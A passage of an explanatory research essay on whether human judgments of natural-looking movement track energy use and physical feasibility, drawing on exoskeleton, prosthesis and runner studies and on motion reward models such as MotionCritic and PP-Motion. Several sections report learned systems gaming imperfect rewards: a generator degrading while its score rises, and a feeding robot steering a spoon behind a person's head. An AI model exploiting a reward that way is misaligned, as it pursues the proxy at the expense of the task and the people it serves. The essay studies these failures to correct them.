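| Knee bends less during ground contact | 0.53 | 68% |
| Shorter strides for the runner's height | 0.44 | 65% |
| More strides per minute | 0.32 | 60% |
| Flatter foot at landing | 0.10 | 53% |

The last correlation was not statistically significant. Runners who landed with a flatter foot did have faster race times, so coaches may have associated this landing with good runners and assumed that it saves energy.

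The best combination of three measures would order about 72% of pairs correctly, and even that figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the combination to fit these runners. A coach would also have to judge the measures by eye. For a runner 1.75 metres tall, the pelvis typically rises and falls by 8 centimetres while the foot is on the ground, and the standard deviation between runners is only 1.2 centimetres. Motion-capture cameras can easily measure a difference that small, but a coach watching a video may not notice it.

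Much of the remaining variation probably comes from factors a camera can't record. Barnes and Kilding cite estimates that breathing accounts for up to 6–7% of the oxygen used in exercise, and that fast-twitch muscle fibres need 1.6 to 2.1 times as much chemical energy as slow-twitch ones to produce the same force.

Coaches largely agree when they judge running style by eye. In *Does Characterizing Global Running Pattern Help to Prescribe Individualized Strength Training*, two coaches scored runners on five visible features, including head bounce and elbow movement, and sorted them into two types. They disagreed about only 8.1% of the runners. *Duty Factor Is a Viable Measure to Classify Spontaneous Running Forms* reports that even an expert's and a novice's scores on this scale typically differ by less than 7%. Raters can therefore agree closely while knowing almost nothing about energy use,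 although developers of reward models often take high agreement as a sign of good data.

Cochrum asked the coaches about economy, not naturalness. People who pick the more natural-looking runner might do better, because they wouldn't be applying a mistaken theory about how the foot should land. But it would be surprising if people judged energy use better when they weren't asked about it. Researchers could settle the question by animating plain figures from recordings like those of Folland and colleagues, having people rate how natural the figures look, and comparing the ratings with the runners' measured energy use. If the ratings ordered only about half of the pairs correctly, they would be no better than chance at predicting economy.

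### What exoskeleton wearers prefer

The wearer of an exoskeleton can feel effort, pressure and balance that an observer cannot. If people could judge energy use at all, they would probably judge it best in their own bodies.

Exoskeleton wearers have stable preferences. Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022), in *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, let 24 people adjust the strength and timing of an ankle exoskeleton's assistance while they walked, without telling them which settings they were changing. Preferred peak torque ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres across people, but typically varied by only 1.7 when the same person repeated the search. People new to the device came to prefer stronger assistance as the experiment went on. The researchers did not compare these preferences with energy use. In the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own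 settings* (2022), Rouse named the effect of preferences on energy as one of the next questions.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans* (Young, Foss and colleagues, 2017), ten people walked with a hip exoskeleton for ten minutes under each of nine conditions. In four the device helped swing the thigh forward at different moments, in four it helped drive the thigh back, and in one it was off. After each change, the wearers indicated whether they preferred the new condition to the previous one. Their preferences had no detectable relation to how much energy they used. Nine of the ten preferred help with the forward swing, although the best timing for it reduced energy use by 6.1% on average, compared with 8.4% for help driving the thigh back.

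Wearers did tend to prefer having the power on, and they usually used less energy that way. That choice resembles the one between runners and cyclists, because people can easily feel whether a motor is helping them without sensing how much energy they save. The experiment produced only eight comparisons per person, so it could have missed a weak relation between preference and energy.

Medrano, Thomas and Rouse (2022), in *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?*, measured how large a change in energy use has to be before wearers notice it. Ten people walked in ankle exoskeletons whose assistance changed every two minutes, and after each change they indicated whether they were exerting themselves more than before. They needed a change of 22.7% on average to be right 75% of the time, although people varied widely. According to the researchers' fitted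 curve, a person with this average threshold would correctly judge a 14% change, about what the best exoskeletons save, 66% of the time. The same person would correctly judge a 5% change 56% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing.

People may still respond to energy savings that they cannot report. Selinger's walkers shifted to step rates that saved them 4–8% of their energy, well below this threshold. Asking people which setting they prefer may therefore miss differences that would show in how they walk if they had time to adapt.

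### Preferred settings that save energy anyway

Devices tuned to the wearer's preference still often save considerable energy. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 11 people used a remote control to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton. They took 11 minutes on average to find the setting they liked best, and with it they used 16.6% less energy than when the device gave no help. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a computer proposed pairs of settings and learned from the wearer's choices. The resulting assistance reduced energy use by 14.5–15.4% compared with unassisted walking.

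These savings show that the preferred settings are good, but they don't show that people prefer them because they save energy. When Schäfer and colleagues moved any one of the four timings by up to 8% of a stride, energy use did not change significantly. A wearer who chose for comfort anywhere in this range would have saved about as much. The preferred timings also varied between people by up to 22.5% of a stride, and the researchers did not search for the setting that minimized each person's energy use. So nobody knows how much more these wearers could have saved, especially by changing several timings at once.

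### Feeling a gait and watching it

People who rate a robot's gait see it but don't feel it. Shepherd and Rouse (2020), in *Comparing preference of ankle–foot stiffness in below-knee amputees and prosthetists*, compared wearers' and observers' judgments of the same walks. Seven people with a below-knee amputation walked with an artificial foot whose stiffness the experimenters changed between walks. Each time, the wearer and several prosthetists, who fit artificial limbs professionally, silently indicated whether they would make the foot stiffer or softer. The prosthetists based their judgments only on watching from the side.

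On average, the prosthetists preferred a foot 26% stiffer than the wearers did. They were also much less consistent. The spread of a person's answers around their own favourite stiffness was 5.6% for wearers and 23% for prosthetists. If the foot is 10% stiffer than a person's favourite, these figures imply that a typical wearer asks for a softer one about 96% of the time and a typical prosthetist about 67%. When the experimenters later let the pairs talk, one prosthetist left the decision largely to the wearer because the changes were too small to see.

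This experiment did not measure energy use, so it does not show whose choice was more economical. Clites, Shepherd and colleagues (2021) did measure it in *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness*. Seven wearers of a similar foot turned a dial to choose their preferred stiffness, and the researchers then tested that setting and others 15% and 30% above and below it. The joints of the two legs moved most alike at the preferred stiffness, but preference had no significant relation to energy use. An observer who could pick out the most even gait would therefore have chosen the same stiffness as the wearers, but that choice would not have shown which stiffness used the least energy.

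## Models trained on human ratings, compared with physics

The tests with runners and prosthesis wearers each included only a few people, because every oxygen measurement takes minutes. Physical feasibility is easier to study at scale, because a simulated body can attempt thousands of movements. Researchers can then compare the results with the scores of a reward model trained on human choices.

### Four clips and a list of faults

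Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions*, asked human annotators 18,260 questions about computer-generated movement and published the answers as a dataset called MotionPercept. Most clips came from MDM, a program that starts with random noise and removes it in 1,000 small steps until a movement remains. Each question showed four 2.5-second clips generated from the same instruction, such as "walk" or "throw", but from different noise. The annotators did not see the instruction. They picked the most natural clip, except in 2.3% of questions, where they answered "all good" or "all bad".

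The ten annotators were ordinary adults, but they followed guidelines on what counted as natural. The preprint of *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) lists six faults that the guidelines illustrated with videos: unnatural poses, movements a human body cannot make, erratic or stuttering motion, limbs that pass through the body, a tilt that would make the figure lose its balance, and drifting instead of walking. The annotators first had to pass a test. An expert then checked a tenth of every batch, and if the expert disagreed with too many of the checked answers (about one in ten), the annotators had to redo the batch.

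To measure agreement, the team gave all ten annotators the same 312 questions. On 82% of them, all ten chose the same option out of six. The instructions and checks must account for some of this agreement, because they pushed everyone toward the expert's standard. The clips themselves may account for more of it, since some faults, such as an arm that twists all the way round, are easy to reject without guidelines. To separate the two causes, the team would have needed a second group to answer the same questions without guidelines.

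A smaller comparison suggests that the annotators' standard is not just a product of their training. In its user studies, the team showed people 120 pairs of clips and asked them simply to pick the better movement or say that the two were almost the same. People preferred one clip in 94 of the pairs, and in 79 of those (84%), a model trained on the annotators' choices also scored that clip higher. The model matches the annotators about as often.

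In each of those pairs, one clip was a recording of a real person and the other was generated by MDM. People preferred the generated movement in 62.5% of pairs and the real movement in 16%. The researchers attribute this to flaws in the recordings. The recorded people must have moved in a physically possible way, so viewers were partly judging the quality of the recordings.

### What MotionCritic learned

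Wang and colleagues trained their model, MotionCritic, on about 46,700 pairs of clips with the Bradley–Terry method and held back about 5,800. Each question yields three pairs, because the chosen clip beat three others. For each frame, the model receives the joint angles and the position of the whole body, but no forces.

MotionCritic matched 85.07% of the held-out choices. Picking the clip with lower jerk matched 65.48%, and a rule based on foot-ground contact matched 71.78%. Combining the model's score with jerk, acceleration and two measures of foot contact raised accuracy only from 84.96% to 85.17% on a subset of the pairs, so the score already contained nearly all the information about the choices that these measures provide. Accuracy fell to 80.13% when the team tested the model only on annotators whose answers were left out of training, so the model is probably learning the tastes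 of particular people to some extent.

The model also gave very low scores to some recordings of real people using objects. If the clip leaves out the object, such as a chair someone is sitting on, the movement can seem to defy gravity. The skiers in the Motion Turing Test may have lost points for a similar reason.

### Labels from a simulator

Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PP-Motion*, gave the MotionPercept clips a second set of labels that do not depend on how the clips look. For each clip, they searched for the most similar movement that a simulated body could perform under the laws of physics, and defined

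physical error = size of the difference between the clip and that movement

The error is zero if the simulated body can reproduce the clip exactly. If the figure in the clip floats or its feet slide, the body has to move differently, and the error grows.

No formula gives the most similar feasible movement, so the team trained a controller to find it by trial and error, rewarding it for keeping the simulated body close to the clip in position, rotation and speed. The team trained it first on all the clips together, then separately on each clip. The separate training reduced the average distance between corresponding joints from 5.6 to 5.0 centimetres on the main set of clips. The clips had not changed, so part of the original 5.6 centimetres came from the controller's lack of skill, and some of that error probably remains. A difficult but possible jump may look infeasible because the controller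 never learned it.

Zhao and colleagues then trained their own model, also called PP-Motion. It has the same design as MotionCritic and learns from the same human choices, but its training also rewards scores that correlate with the simulator's labels. The table compares several ways of scoring the held-out MDM clips.

| Score | Raters' choices matched | Correlation with feasibility |
|---|---|---|
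| Less foot sliding | 52.5% | 0.219 |
| Less floating | 55.1% | 0.382 |
| Closeness to a recording of the same action | 62.7% | 0.467 |
| Foot contact that fits the body's acceleration | 64.8% | 0.441 |
| MotionCritic | 85.07% | 0.329 |
| PP-Motion | 85.18% | 0.727 |

MotionCritic predicts human ratings far better than any of the simple measures, but three of those measures track feasibility better than it does. One of the three is closeness to a recording, which measures only resemblance. Squaring the correlations shows that MotionCritic's scores account for about 11% of the variation in feasibility and PP-Motion's for 53%. The published rank correlations imply that MotionCritic orders about 61% of pairs the same way the simulator does, and PP-Motion about 73%.

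One might object that MotionCritic learned only to compare clips of the same action, so a correlation across all actions treats it unfairly. But Zhao and colleagues also list the correlations for 12 single actions. MotionCritic's average about 0.24, and two of them are negative. (The same list gives its overall correlation as 0.287 instead of 0.329, which makes little difference here.)

The same human choices therefore fit two scores that differ greatly in physical content. This is possible because raters chose only the best of four clips, which narrows the 24 possible orders to six. In one example from *PP-Motion*, the raters rejected three clips of the same action alike, but the new model scored them −7.5, −1.7 and −0.5, consistent with their results in the simulator. Each model also gets about 15% of the pairs wrong, and if they make different mistakes, they could disagree on up to 30%.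 An engineer who checked only the agreement with raters could not tell which model contained more physics.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the physical labels also helped their model predict human judgments. But the difference between 85.07% and 85.18% is about six pairs out of 5,800, and MotionCritic's accuracy varies by more than that from one training run to the next. The result does show that a model can learn much more physics without agreeing less with these raters.

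However, a feasible movement may not be efficient. Lifting each knee to the chest while walking uses a lot of extra energy, but a simulated body with strong enough legs can copy it, so its physical error can be close to zero. The reward that Zhao and colleagues describe for the controller has no term for effort. The labels don't measure safety either, since a walker who would fall if nudged slightly can still complete a 2.5-second clip on an empty floor.

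### Two results for one test

Both papers also test MotionCritic on clips from FLAME, a different generator trained on different recordings. The judge, who had not labelled the MDM clips, picked the worst of four clips instead of the best because FLAME's clips are steadier but less varied. Wang and colleagues report that MotionCritic matched 81.43% of these choices, while Zhao and colleagues report 67.66%.

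The size of the test does not explain the gap, because the two percentages correspond to exactly 491 and 408 of the 603 pairs in the FLAME set, which come from 201 questions. Both papers also list the same accuracy, to within a hundredth of a point, for five simpler measures on this set. If Zhao and colleagues calculated those figures themselves, the labels must have been the same too, and the most likely cause would be a difference in the version of MotionCritic or in how each team prepared the clips for it. Wang and colleagues have published their code and data, so other researchers can rerun the test.

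PP-Motion matched people's choices on 415 FLAME pairs, or 68.82%. MotionCritic matched seven fewer in the test by Zhao and colleagues, but 76 more in its original test. If the original figure is right, learning physics made PP-Motion worse at predicting people's choices on unfamiliar clips. If Zhao and colleagues ran MotionCritic incorrectly, that could also have distorted its correlation with feasibility on FLAME, which they give as 0.152. The results for MDM clips don't have this problem, because the two papers agree on MotionCritic's accuracy there.

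### Training a generator on the score

A score that predicts human ratings well on existing clips can still be a poor target for training. Wang and colleagues took a version of MDM already trained for 350,000 steps and trained it for 800 more, adding MotionCritic's score to the training objective. At each step, MDM generated movements, MotionCritic scored them, and the program calculated which small changes to MDM would raise the scores.

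As safeguards, the team penalized large changes from one step to the next and gave no extra reward for scores above 12, about the highest that real recordings receive. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* reports that without this cap, the scores of a few movements rose while the generator's overall quality fell. MotionCritic's scores also change sharply with small changes to a natural movement, which makes them harder to optimize safely.

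The table gives the results. The distance from real motion, known as FID, compares the statistics of generated movements with those of recordings. For a single feature, it is

distance = (difference between the means)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

Action accuracy is the share of clips in which a separate program recognizes the requested action. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which users preferred the new version, then the share in which they preferred the original.

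| Step | MotionCritic score | Distance from real motion | Action accuracy | Users: new vs original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.64 | 0.13 | 0.98 | – |
| 200 | 1.79 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 56% vs 39% |
| 400 | 2.54 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 58% vs 33% |
| 600 | 2.78 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 72% vs 25% |
| 700 | 3.45 | 0.54 | 0.92 | not tested |
| 800 | 2.73 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 75% vs 17% |

Up to step 600, training on the score produced movements that users liked better, and the generator still produced the requested actions. By step 700 the score had peaked, but the distance from real motion had quadrupled and action accuracy had begun to fall. By step 800 the program failed to recognize the requested action in 12% of clips, up from 2% at the start.

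Users compared clips from steps 600 and 800, but not 700. They preferred step 800 in 67% of comparisons and step 600 in 25%. They did not see the instructions, so they had no reason to object if a figure that was supposed to drink did something else gracefully. MotionCritic's score was nearly the same at both steps, so it doesn't explain their preference.

The increase in distance from real motion is weaker evidence of damage than the loss of action accuracy. The recordings of real motion have flaws, and people often prefer generated movements to them, so a generator may improve by moving away from them. The error in how well foot contact fits the body's acceleration is more worrying for feasibility. It rose from 0.00095 at the start to 0.0017 at step 700, then fell to 0.0012. Wang and colleagues conclude that this measure does not reflect human preference well. But it tracks the simulator's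 labels better than their own score does, so the movements may have become less feasible while they came to look better.

Running the simulator on clips from each step would settle this. Zhao and colleagues ran it on MDM before and after 100 steps of training on their own score, and the average change the simulated body had to make fell from 7.6 to 6.3 centimetres. They did not report the same test for training on MotionCritic, or ask people which movements they preferred.

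### A score that rewards the wrong feature

Researchers had seen a more extreme form of this failure in simulated robots before MotionCritic existed. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call it reward misidentification, which means that a learned reward predicts new preferences accurately but a machine trained on it behaves badly. They gave each task a known true reward and had a computer use it to make 52,326 comparisons, so the reward model had plenty of data, free of human mistakes. They then trained one robot on the true reward and another on the learned one.

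| Task | New choices matched | Success, true reward | Success, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 83% | 10% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 99% | 60% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 97% | 1% |

In the feeding task, the robot brings a spoon to a person's mouth, nearly always from the front. If d is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it, a reward of −|d| would favour bringing the spoon to the mouth. The learned reward behaved more like −d. The two rewards are equal at distances of 20, 10 and 0 centimetres, so they cannot be distinguished by comparing such movements. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, −|d| gives −10, but −d gives +10. The robot trained on the learned reward moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head.

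In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun it at high speed. The learned reward gave this behaviour 45.0 points and successful reaching 3.4. Tien and colleagues found that the robot reached better as they removed more of the irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds. Some models that matched over 99% of the choices in new comparisons still produced bad behaviour, so MotionCritic's 85% accuracy does not guarantee that it rewards the right features.

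Later work describes the same kind of fault under other names. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares it to a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so a program learns to run right instead of looking for the coin. *EasyTune* (2026) gives examples from generators trained to match written descriptions of movement. If the description says that a person lifts the right foot once and sets it down, a generator may show the person lifting it repeatedly, because more lifting earns more reward. The paper recommends penalizing departures from the original generator and stopping training early, at a point chosen using separate data. *MotionRFT* (2026) warns that training on human preference alone may harm other qualities of movement, and uses a reward model that scores several qualities.

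Asking raters more specific questions may also help. For *PhyMotion* (2026), annotators compared generated videos and said separately which showed the more correct body, the more plausible balance and the more natural motion. With separate answers, researchers can find clips that look natural but badly balanced, which they would miss if they asked only about naturalness. An existing video reward model's motion score correlated weakly with all three sets of answers, at 0.16 to 0.18.

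Another approach is to give the reward model physical measurements. Liu and colleagues, whose specialists compared simulated humanoid robots, give their model 539 numbers per frame, including the forces at the feet. All their clips came from a physics simulator, so every movement was feasible for the simulated robot, and the raters were judging how well it moved. The model's score differs from a simple comparison of poses. On movements that normally involve objects, one controller had a smaller joint-angle error than another (0.111 versus 0.128 radians) but received about half the other's score. The labels still come from people watching video.

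Tien and colleagues recommend covering a wider range of behaviour and collecting new preferences during training. Christiano's raters kept judging Hopper's latest backflip attempts as it trained, whereas MotionCritic stayed fixed while the generator changed. With new ratings, MotionCritic could have learned to penalize new faults as they appeared, but only faults that raters notice. The MotionPercept annotators had instructions to reject sliding feet, yet they chose the clip with less sliding, by one measure, only 52.5% of the time.

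## Saving energy and copying people in simulated bodies and robots

The annotators who trained MotionCritic judged clips of movements that nobody had designed to save energy. Researchers working with a simulated body can choose a quantity, such as energy use, have a computer search for the movement that minimizes it, and see whether the result looks human. They can also train a robot to copy people and measure how much energy it then uses. If people move in a way that minimizes a quantity robots also need to minimize, both methods should produce similar gaits.

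### Simulated walkers that save work or effort

In very simple models, saving work is enough to produce recognizable gaits. In *The Cost of Leg Forces in Bipedal Locomotion*, Rebula and Kuo (2015) explain that minimizing only the mechanical work of a two-legged model's legs produces both walking and running, with no recordings to copy. The model also reproduces the broad pattern of force between foot and ground, with two peaks per step in walking and one in running, but the peaks are far too high and sudden. Penalizing the size of the force did not fix this. The forces became smooth only when Rebula and Kuo penalized both work and the rate at which force changes. The model then accounted for 96% of the variation in people's force during a walking step. Wong and colleagues found evidence of a similar penalty when people swung their arms.

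Models with muscles allow other costs. A muscle's activation is a number from 0 (relaxed) to 1 (fully active), and a common cost is

effort = sum over all muscles of (activation)^p

The exponent p affects how muscles share the work. Suppose two muscles can do a task with activations of 0.5 and 0.1, or of 0.3 each. With p = 1, the penalty is 0.6 for both options. With p = 2, it is 0.26 for the uneven option and 0.18 for the even one, and with p = 10 it is about 80 times as large for the uneven option. High exponents therefore protect the most heavily loaded muscle from fatigue. People also seem to protect heavily loaded muscles, since the walkers in *Humans trade off whole-body energy cost to avoid overburdening muscles while walking* used extra energy to spare a few muscles.

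According to *A PRISMA systematic review through time on predictive musculoskeletal simulations*, 73% of the studies that use optimization do so to reduce effort or energy. The review describes how Ackermann and van den Bogert in 2010 compared objective functions that raised muscle activation to different exponents. Some of these functions used low exponents and gave large muscles more weight, so they roughly measured the total amount of active muscle. Simulated walkers that minimized these functions kept their knees straighter after landing than walkers that minimized fatigue, and hit the ground harder as a result.

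More recent simulations often add other goals to make up for such faults. *Minimization of metabolic cost of transport predicts changes in gait mechanics* notes that minimizing energy alone produces a human-like gait, but with some limitations, so its simulations also penalize hard landings and head movement. *Predicting gait adaptations due to ankle plantarflexor muscle weakness and contracture* combines saving metabolic energy with avoiding falls, avoiding injury and keeping the head steady. People may well care about all of these, but the more goals researchers need to add, the less of the human look they can attribute to saving energy.

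### Adding costs until the walk looks human

Falisse, Serrancolí and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid predictive simulations with complex musculoskeletal models*, tested which terms a realistic walk needs. Their simulated person had 92 muscles in the legs and trunk, and minimized

cost = 1/distance × ∫ [w₁ × (energy rate)² + w₂ × (muscle activity)² + w₃ × (joint acceleration)² + w₄ × (passive joint torque)² + w₅ × (arm effort)²] dt

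The passive torques come from ligaments and other tissues that resist when a joint nears the end of its range. The researchers adjusted the weights w₁ to w₅ by hand until the simulation walked like a person. They judged this by comparing its movements and forces with recordings and by watching the animation. They also set the speed at 1.33 metres per second and required the left and right steps to mirror each other. The resulting walk used 3.55 joules per kilogram per metre, within the range measured in people.

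They then changed or removed one term at a time. Adding up energy without squaring it, as most earlier studies had done, made the trunk sway too much. Leaving energy out also increased the sway and widened the steps. Without the muscle-activity term, several muscles worked unrealistically hard, which a person watching only the moving skeleton might not notice.

The researchers chose the weights to make the walk look human, so the resemblance is weak evidence that people minimize this formula. The same weights also worked under new conditions, which is stronger evidence. As the required speed increased, the simulation switched from walking to running at 2.23 metres per second, slightly above the 1.89 to 2.16 reported for people. When Falisse and colleagues weakened the hip muscles by up to 90%, the simulated walker took wider steps and swayed from side to side, as some patients with weak hips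 do. Most raters would probably call that gait unnatural, yet it gave the lowest value of the formula that the computer found for that body. Training the weakened walker to look healthy would have raised that value.

Even in the best version of the healthy walk, the knee stayed visibly straighter than a person's in the middle of each step, and the ankle extended less at push-off. Falisse and colleagues suspect that the knee stayed straight because nothing in the simulation could upset the walker's balance. People may tense opposing muscles to stay stable, so the researchers imitated this by raising the minimum activation of every muscle from 0.05 to 0.1. The knee then bent more, as a person's does, but the walk used 5.10 joules per kilogram per metre, 44% more energy than before. Tensing all those muscles uses energy however the knee moves, so the bend itself may account for little of the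 increase.

Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking*, used trial-and-error learning instead of a direct search for the best movement. Their simulated walkers maximized

reward = speed reward − effort − pain

The speed reward grew until the walker reached 1.2 metres per second. Effort included the cube of muscle activation, abrupt changes in muscle commands and the number of active muscles. "Pain" meant pushing a joint past its limit or landing with a force of more than 1.2 times body weight. Training gradually increased the effort penalty as long as the walker kept performing well, because a heavy penalty at the start stopped it from learning to walk.

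The team measured resemblance by comparing the simulated hip, knee and ankle angles with recordings of people. It calculated the share of the gait cycle in which the simulated angle was within one standard deviation of the human average.

| Simulated body | Muscles | Share of cycle within the human range |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional | 18 | 67% |
| Three-dimensional | 22 | 73% |
| Three-dimensional | 90 | 50% |
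| Three-dimensional, different simulator | 80 | 43% |

If people's joint angles follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person's angles would fall within that range about 68% of the time. By this measure, the two simpler bodies had a gait about as typical as a real person's, but the two complex ones did not.

The walkers never copied a recording, but the researchers chose the fixed weights by comparing the results with average human gait. They used the same weights for all four bodies rather than fitting each one separately.

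Removing the pain terms made the gait least human. Without them, nothing discouraged the walker from bending its knee backwards until the joint locked, which saves muscle effort. Schumacher and colleagues also replaced their effort term with metabolic energy or cost of transport. The walkers sometimes used little muscle activity, but they moved less like people. The researchers suspect that saving energy is not enough to produce a human gait when the learning method can find unusual solutions.

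### An energy limit for a small robot

Robots also learn unusual ways to save energy. In one test, Choi and colleagues penalized the work of a humanoid robot's motors without also rewarding steady progress. Some of the resulting controllers moved the robot along on one leg, while others made it walk but used considerably more energy than usual.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, had trouble with energy penalties on BRUCE, a robot 70 centimetres tall that weighs 4.8 kilograms. They tried nine strengths of penalty. Weak penalties saved little energy, and strong ones made the robot unstable. They therefore replaced the penalty with a limit, training the robot to maximize

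reward − λ₁ × (energy − energy limit) − λ₂ × (asymmetry − asymmetry limit)

The training program raises λ₁ when the robot uses more energy than the limit and lowers it, but never below zero, when the robot uses less. Engineers can therefore set a limit in joules instead of choosing an abstract weight. For walking at 0.1 metres per second, the team chose 60 joules in 24 seconds, or 2.5 watts. Of the five limits they first tried, this one best balanced saving energy and staying upright. The asymmetry limit works the same way. It requires that if the robot's situation were mirrored, left for right, its action would be too.

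On the real robot, at about 0.12 metres per second, the controller with the energy limit used 1.7 watts on average. A controller trained with an energy penalty used 3.9 watts, and a conventional one that plans its steps from a model of the robot used 9.1 watts. The controller with the energy limit also kept the knees straighter, needed less knee torque and moved the body up and down less.

The controller with the energy penalty also had a term for symmetry, and its other rewards were the same, so the stricter treatment of energy is the most likely cause of the straighter knees. But other terms also shaped the gait. Huang and colleagues found the walk unnatural without the asymmetry limit. Their rewards also specified when each foot should touch the ground, how high it should lift and how upright the body should be, which would make almost any gait look more like a walk.

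People save energy by landing on the heel and rolling forward onto the toes, but BRUCE did not learn to walk this way. Huang and colleagues argue that, with BRUCE's present hardware, this gait would need extra control effort and a higher leg swing, which would take more energy at the hip and knee, but they did not measure it. If they are right, raters who prefer heel-to-toe steps would be favoring a gait that wastes this robot's energy, although those who prefer straighter knees would be favoring one that saves some.

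Rewarding robots for saving energy also fails to produce a human-like run in some cases. One of the comparison methods in *GaitSpan* combines several controllers trained with energy-saving rewards. Even at high speeds, the robot hardly left the ground, and it followed the commanded speed poorly. People run at high speeds partly because it uses less energy than walking that fast. A robot without elastic tendons may not save energy by running, so energy-saving rewards may not lead it to run.

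### A robot that ran at walking speed

Training a robot to copy people tests whether human-like movement also saves energy. *GaitSpan* compares two controllers for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot of about 33 kilograms. The team's own controller starts from a trained walk and extends it to higher speeds. Its rewards treat each leg as a spring that compresses and rebounds, and encourage the robot to leave the ground when it must move fast. The other controller uses a motion prior trained on recordings of human movement.

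The team judged the imitator's posture and coordination to be more human-like, but did not ask independent raters. At commanded speeds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 metres per second, the imitator kept much the same running pattern, with both feet off the ground for a substantial time even at the slowest speed, when people usually walk. So although it held its body like a person, it did not use the gait a person would at that speed. A rater who saw a short clip and did not know the commanded speed might still have preferred it.

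Running this slowly wastes energy, as a rough calculation shows. To lift a 33-kilogram robot an extra 3 centimetres at each step, the motors must supply about 10 joules, and without springs they must absorb about as much on landing. If each step covers 25 centimetres, this adds nearly 80 joules of joint work per metre, more than half of what the same robot needs for ordinary walking.

The imitator used substantially more energy than the other controller at low and middle speeds, but a similar amount near the highest speeds. *GaitSpan* plots these results but gives no percentages. It measures energy over time, not per metre, so moving faster than commanded would also have raised the imitator's figure. The imitator followed the commanded speed less accurately than the other controller. The team also had to adapt the imitation method to a task it wasn't designed for, and may have tuned it less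 thoroughly than their own method.

### Walking recordings that saved energy

Choi and colleagues found that copying people reduced energy use in the same type of robot. They trained their motion prior on 127 recordings of walking and none of running, and imitation made up a tenth of the total reward. They also tested an aid inspired by passive walkers, which are machines without motors that can walk down a gentle slope.

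For the second aid, the simulator tilts gravity by up to 5 degrees early in training, so that flat ground acts like a downhill slope. This pulls a 33-kilogram robot forward with a force of about 28 newtons. Extra rewards encourage steady progress and discourage adding energy through the motors. The program then gradually removes the tilt and the extra rewards, and the robot finishes training under normal gravity. In a separate test that kept the tilt on throughout training, the robot used about twice as much energy at 2 metres per second as one trained without the tilt.

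The table gives the cost of transport for forward walking. The simulation figures compare the controllers over the same range of actual speeds.

| Training | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rewards | 0.564 | 0.581 |
| With tilted gravity | 0.543 | 0.555 |
| With human recordings | 0.498 | 0.521 |
| With both | 0.459 | 0.436 |

In simulation, the recordings alone reduced energy use by about 12%, though the saving varied considerably between training runs. The real robot used about 10% less energy when walking forward, and saved more when walking backward and sideways, which the recordings did not include. These robot tests used only one trained controller of each kind and between two and six walks in each direction.

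The imitators were less reliable, however. With the recordings alone, the simulated robot got stuck in 16% of attempts to walk forward, compared with 0.02% under the standard rewards, and it took longer to reach the commanded speed. The cost of transport excludes attempts where the robot covered less than half a metre, so an engineer who looked only at energy use would have missed this controller's main drawback. Adding the tilted-gravity training reduced the rate of getting stuck to 5%.

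A person watching the real robots could also have noticed some differences between the controllers but not others. The robots walked with visibly bent knees under the two controllers trained without the recordings, and stood straighter and swung their arms more naturally under the two trained with them. But Choi and colleagues found it hard to tell apart the two trained with recordings, although one used 16% less energy than the other. Raters who preferred the upright walk would have correctly ordered four of the six possible pairs of controllers by energy use, but would have had to guess at the other two.

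Several differences between the projects could explain why copying people saved energy here but wasted it in *GaitSpan*. The robot that learned only from walking had no running to imitate at low speeds, and nine-tenths of its reward came from other goals. Choi and colleagues also compared their imitator with a robot that walked with bent knees, a fault that human recordings could correct, whereas the imitator in *GaitSpan* was compared with a controller built on a good walk. In the earlier example of a person and a robot with different best step rates, imitation likewise helped a robot that moved badly and could harm one that already moved well.

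### What a recording leaves out

A recording of a walk shows how fast each joint turns but not the torque, and a motor's power is the product of the two. The torque depends on the masses that the joint has to move, and these differ between a person and a robot. Suppose that a robot's leg carries a motor that weighs one kilogram. The torque needed to swing a small mass back and forth grows with

mass × (distance from the joint)²

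A motor's moment of inertia about the hip grows with the square of its distance from the hip. Swinging a motor mounted 40 centimetres below the hip, near the knee, therefore takes 16 times as much torque as swinging the same motor through the same angles from 10 centimetres below. But a discriminator that sees only joint angles and positions would give both legs the same score.

Another difference is that tendons reduce the work muscles have to do. Suppose an ankle has to absorb 10 joules as the body moves over the foot, then deliver 16 joules to push off. If a tendon stores the 10 joules and returns 9, the muscles need to supply only 7. A motor without a spring has to do 10 joules of braking and 16 of pushing, which add up to 26 under the usual measure of robot energy.

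Joint angles and torques do not determine how much energy even a human leg uses. *Human Leg Model Predicts Muscle Forces, States, and Energetics during Walking* (Markowitz and Herr, 2016) explains that different combinations of muscle and tendon action can produce the same torque. Models with standard muscle and tendon settings tend to considerably overestimate the energy used in walking, perhaps because they do not account properly for elasticity.

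Choi and colleagues found signs of this mismatch when they examined which leg joints drove their robots forward. The table compares the robots with published figures for people. The human ranges come from separate estimates, so they need not add up to 100%.

| | Hip | Knee | Ankle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, standard rewards | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| Robot, with human recordings | 72% | 17% | 11% |
| People | 40–50% | 14–17% | 40–50% |

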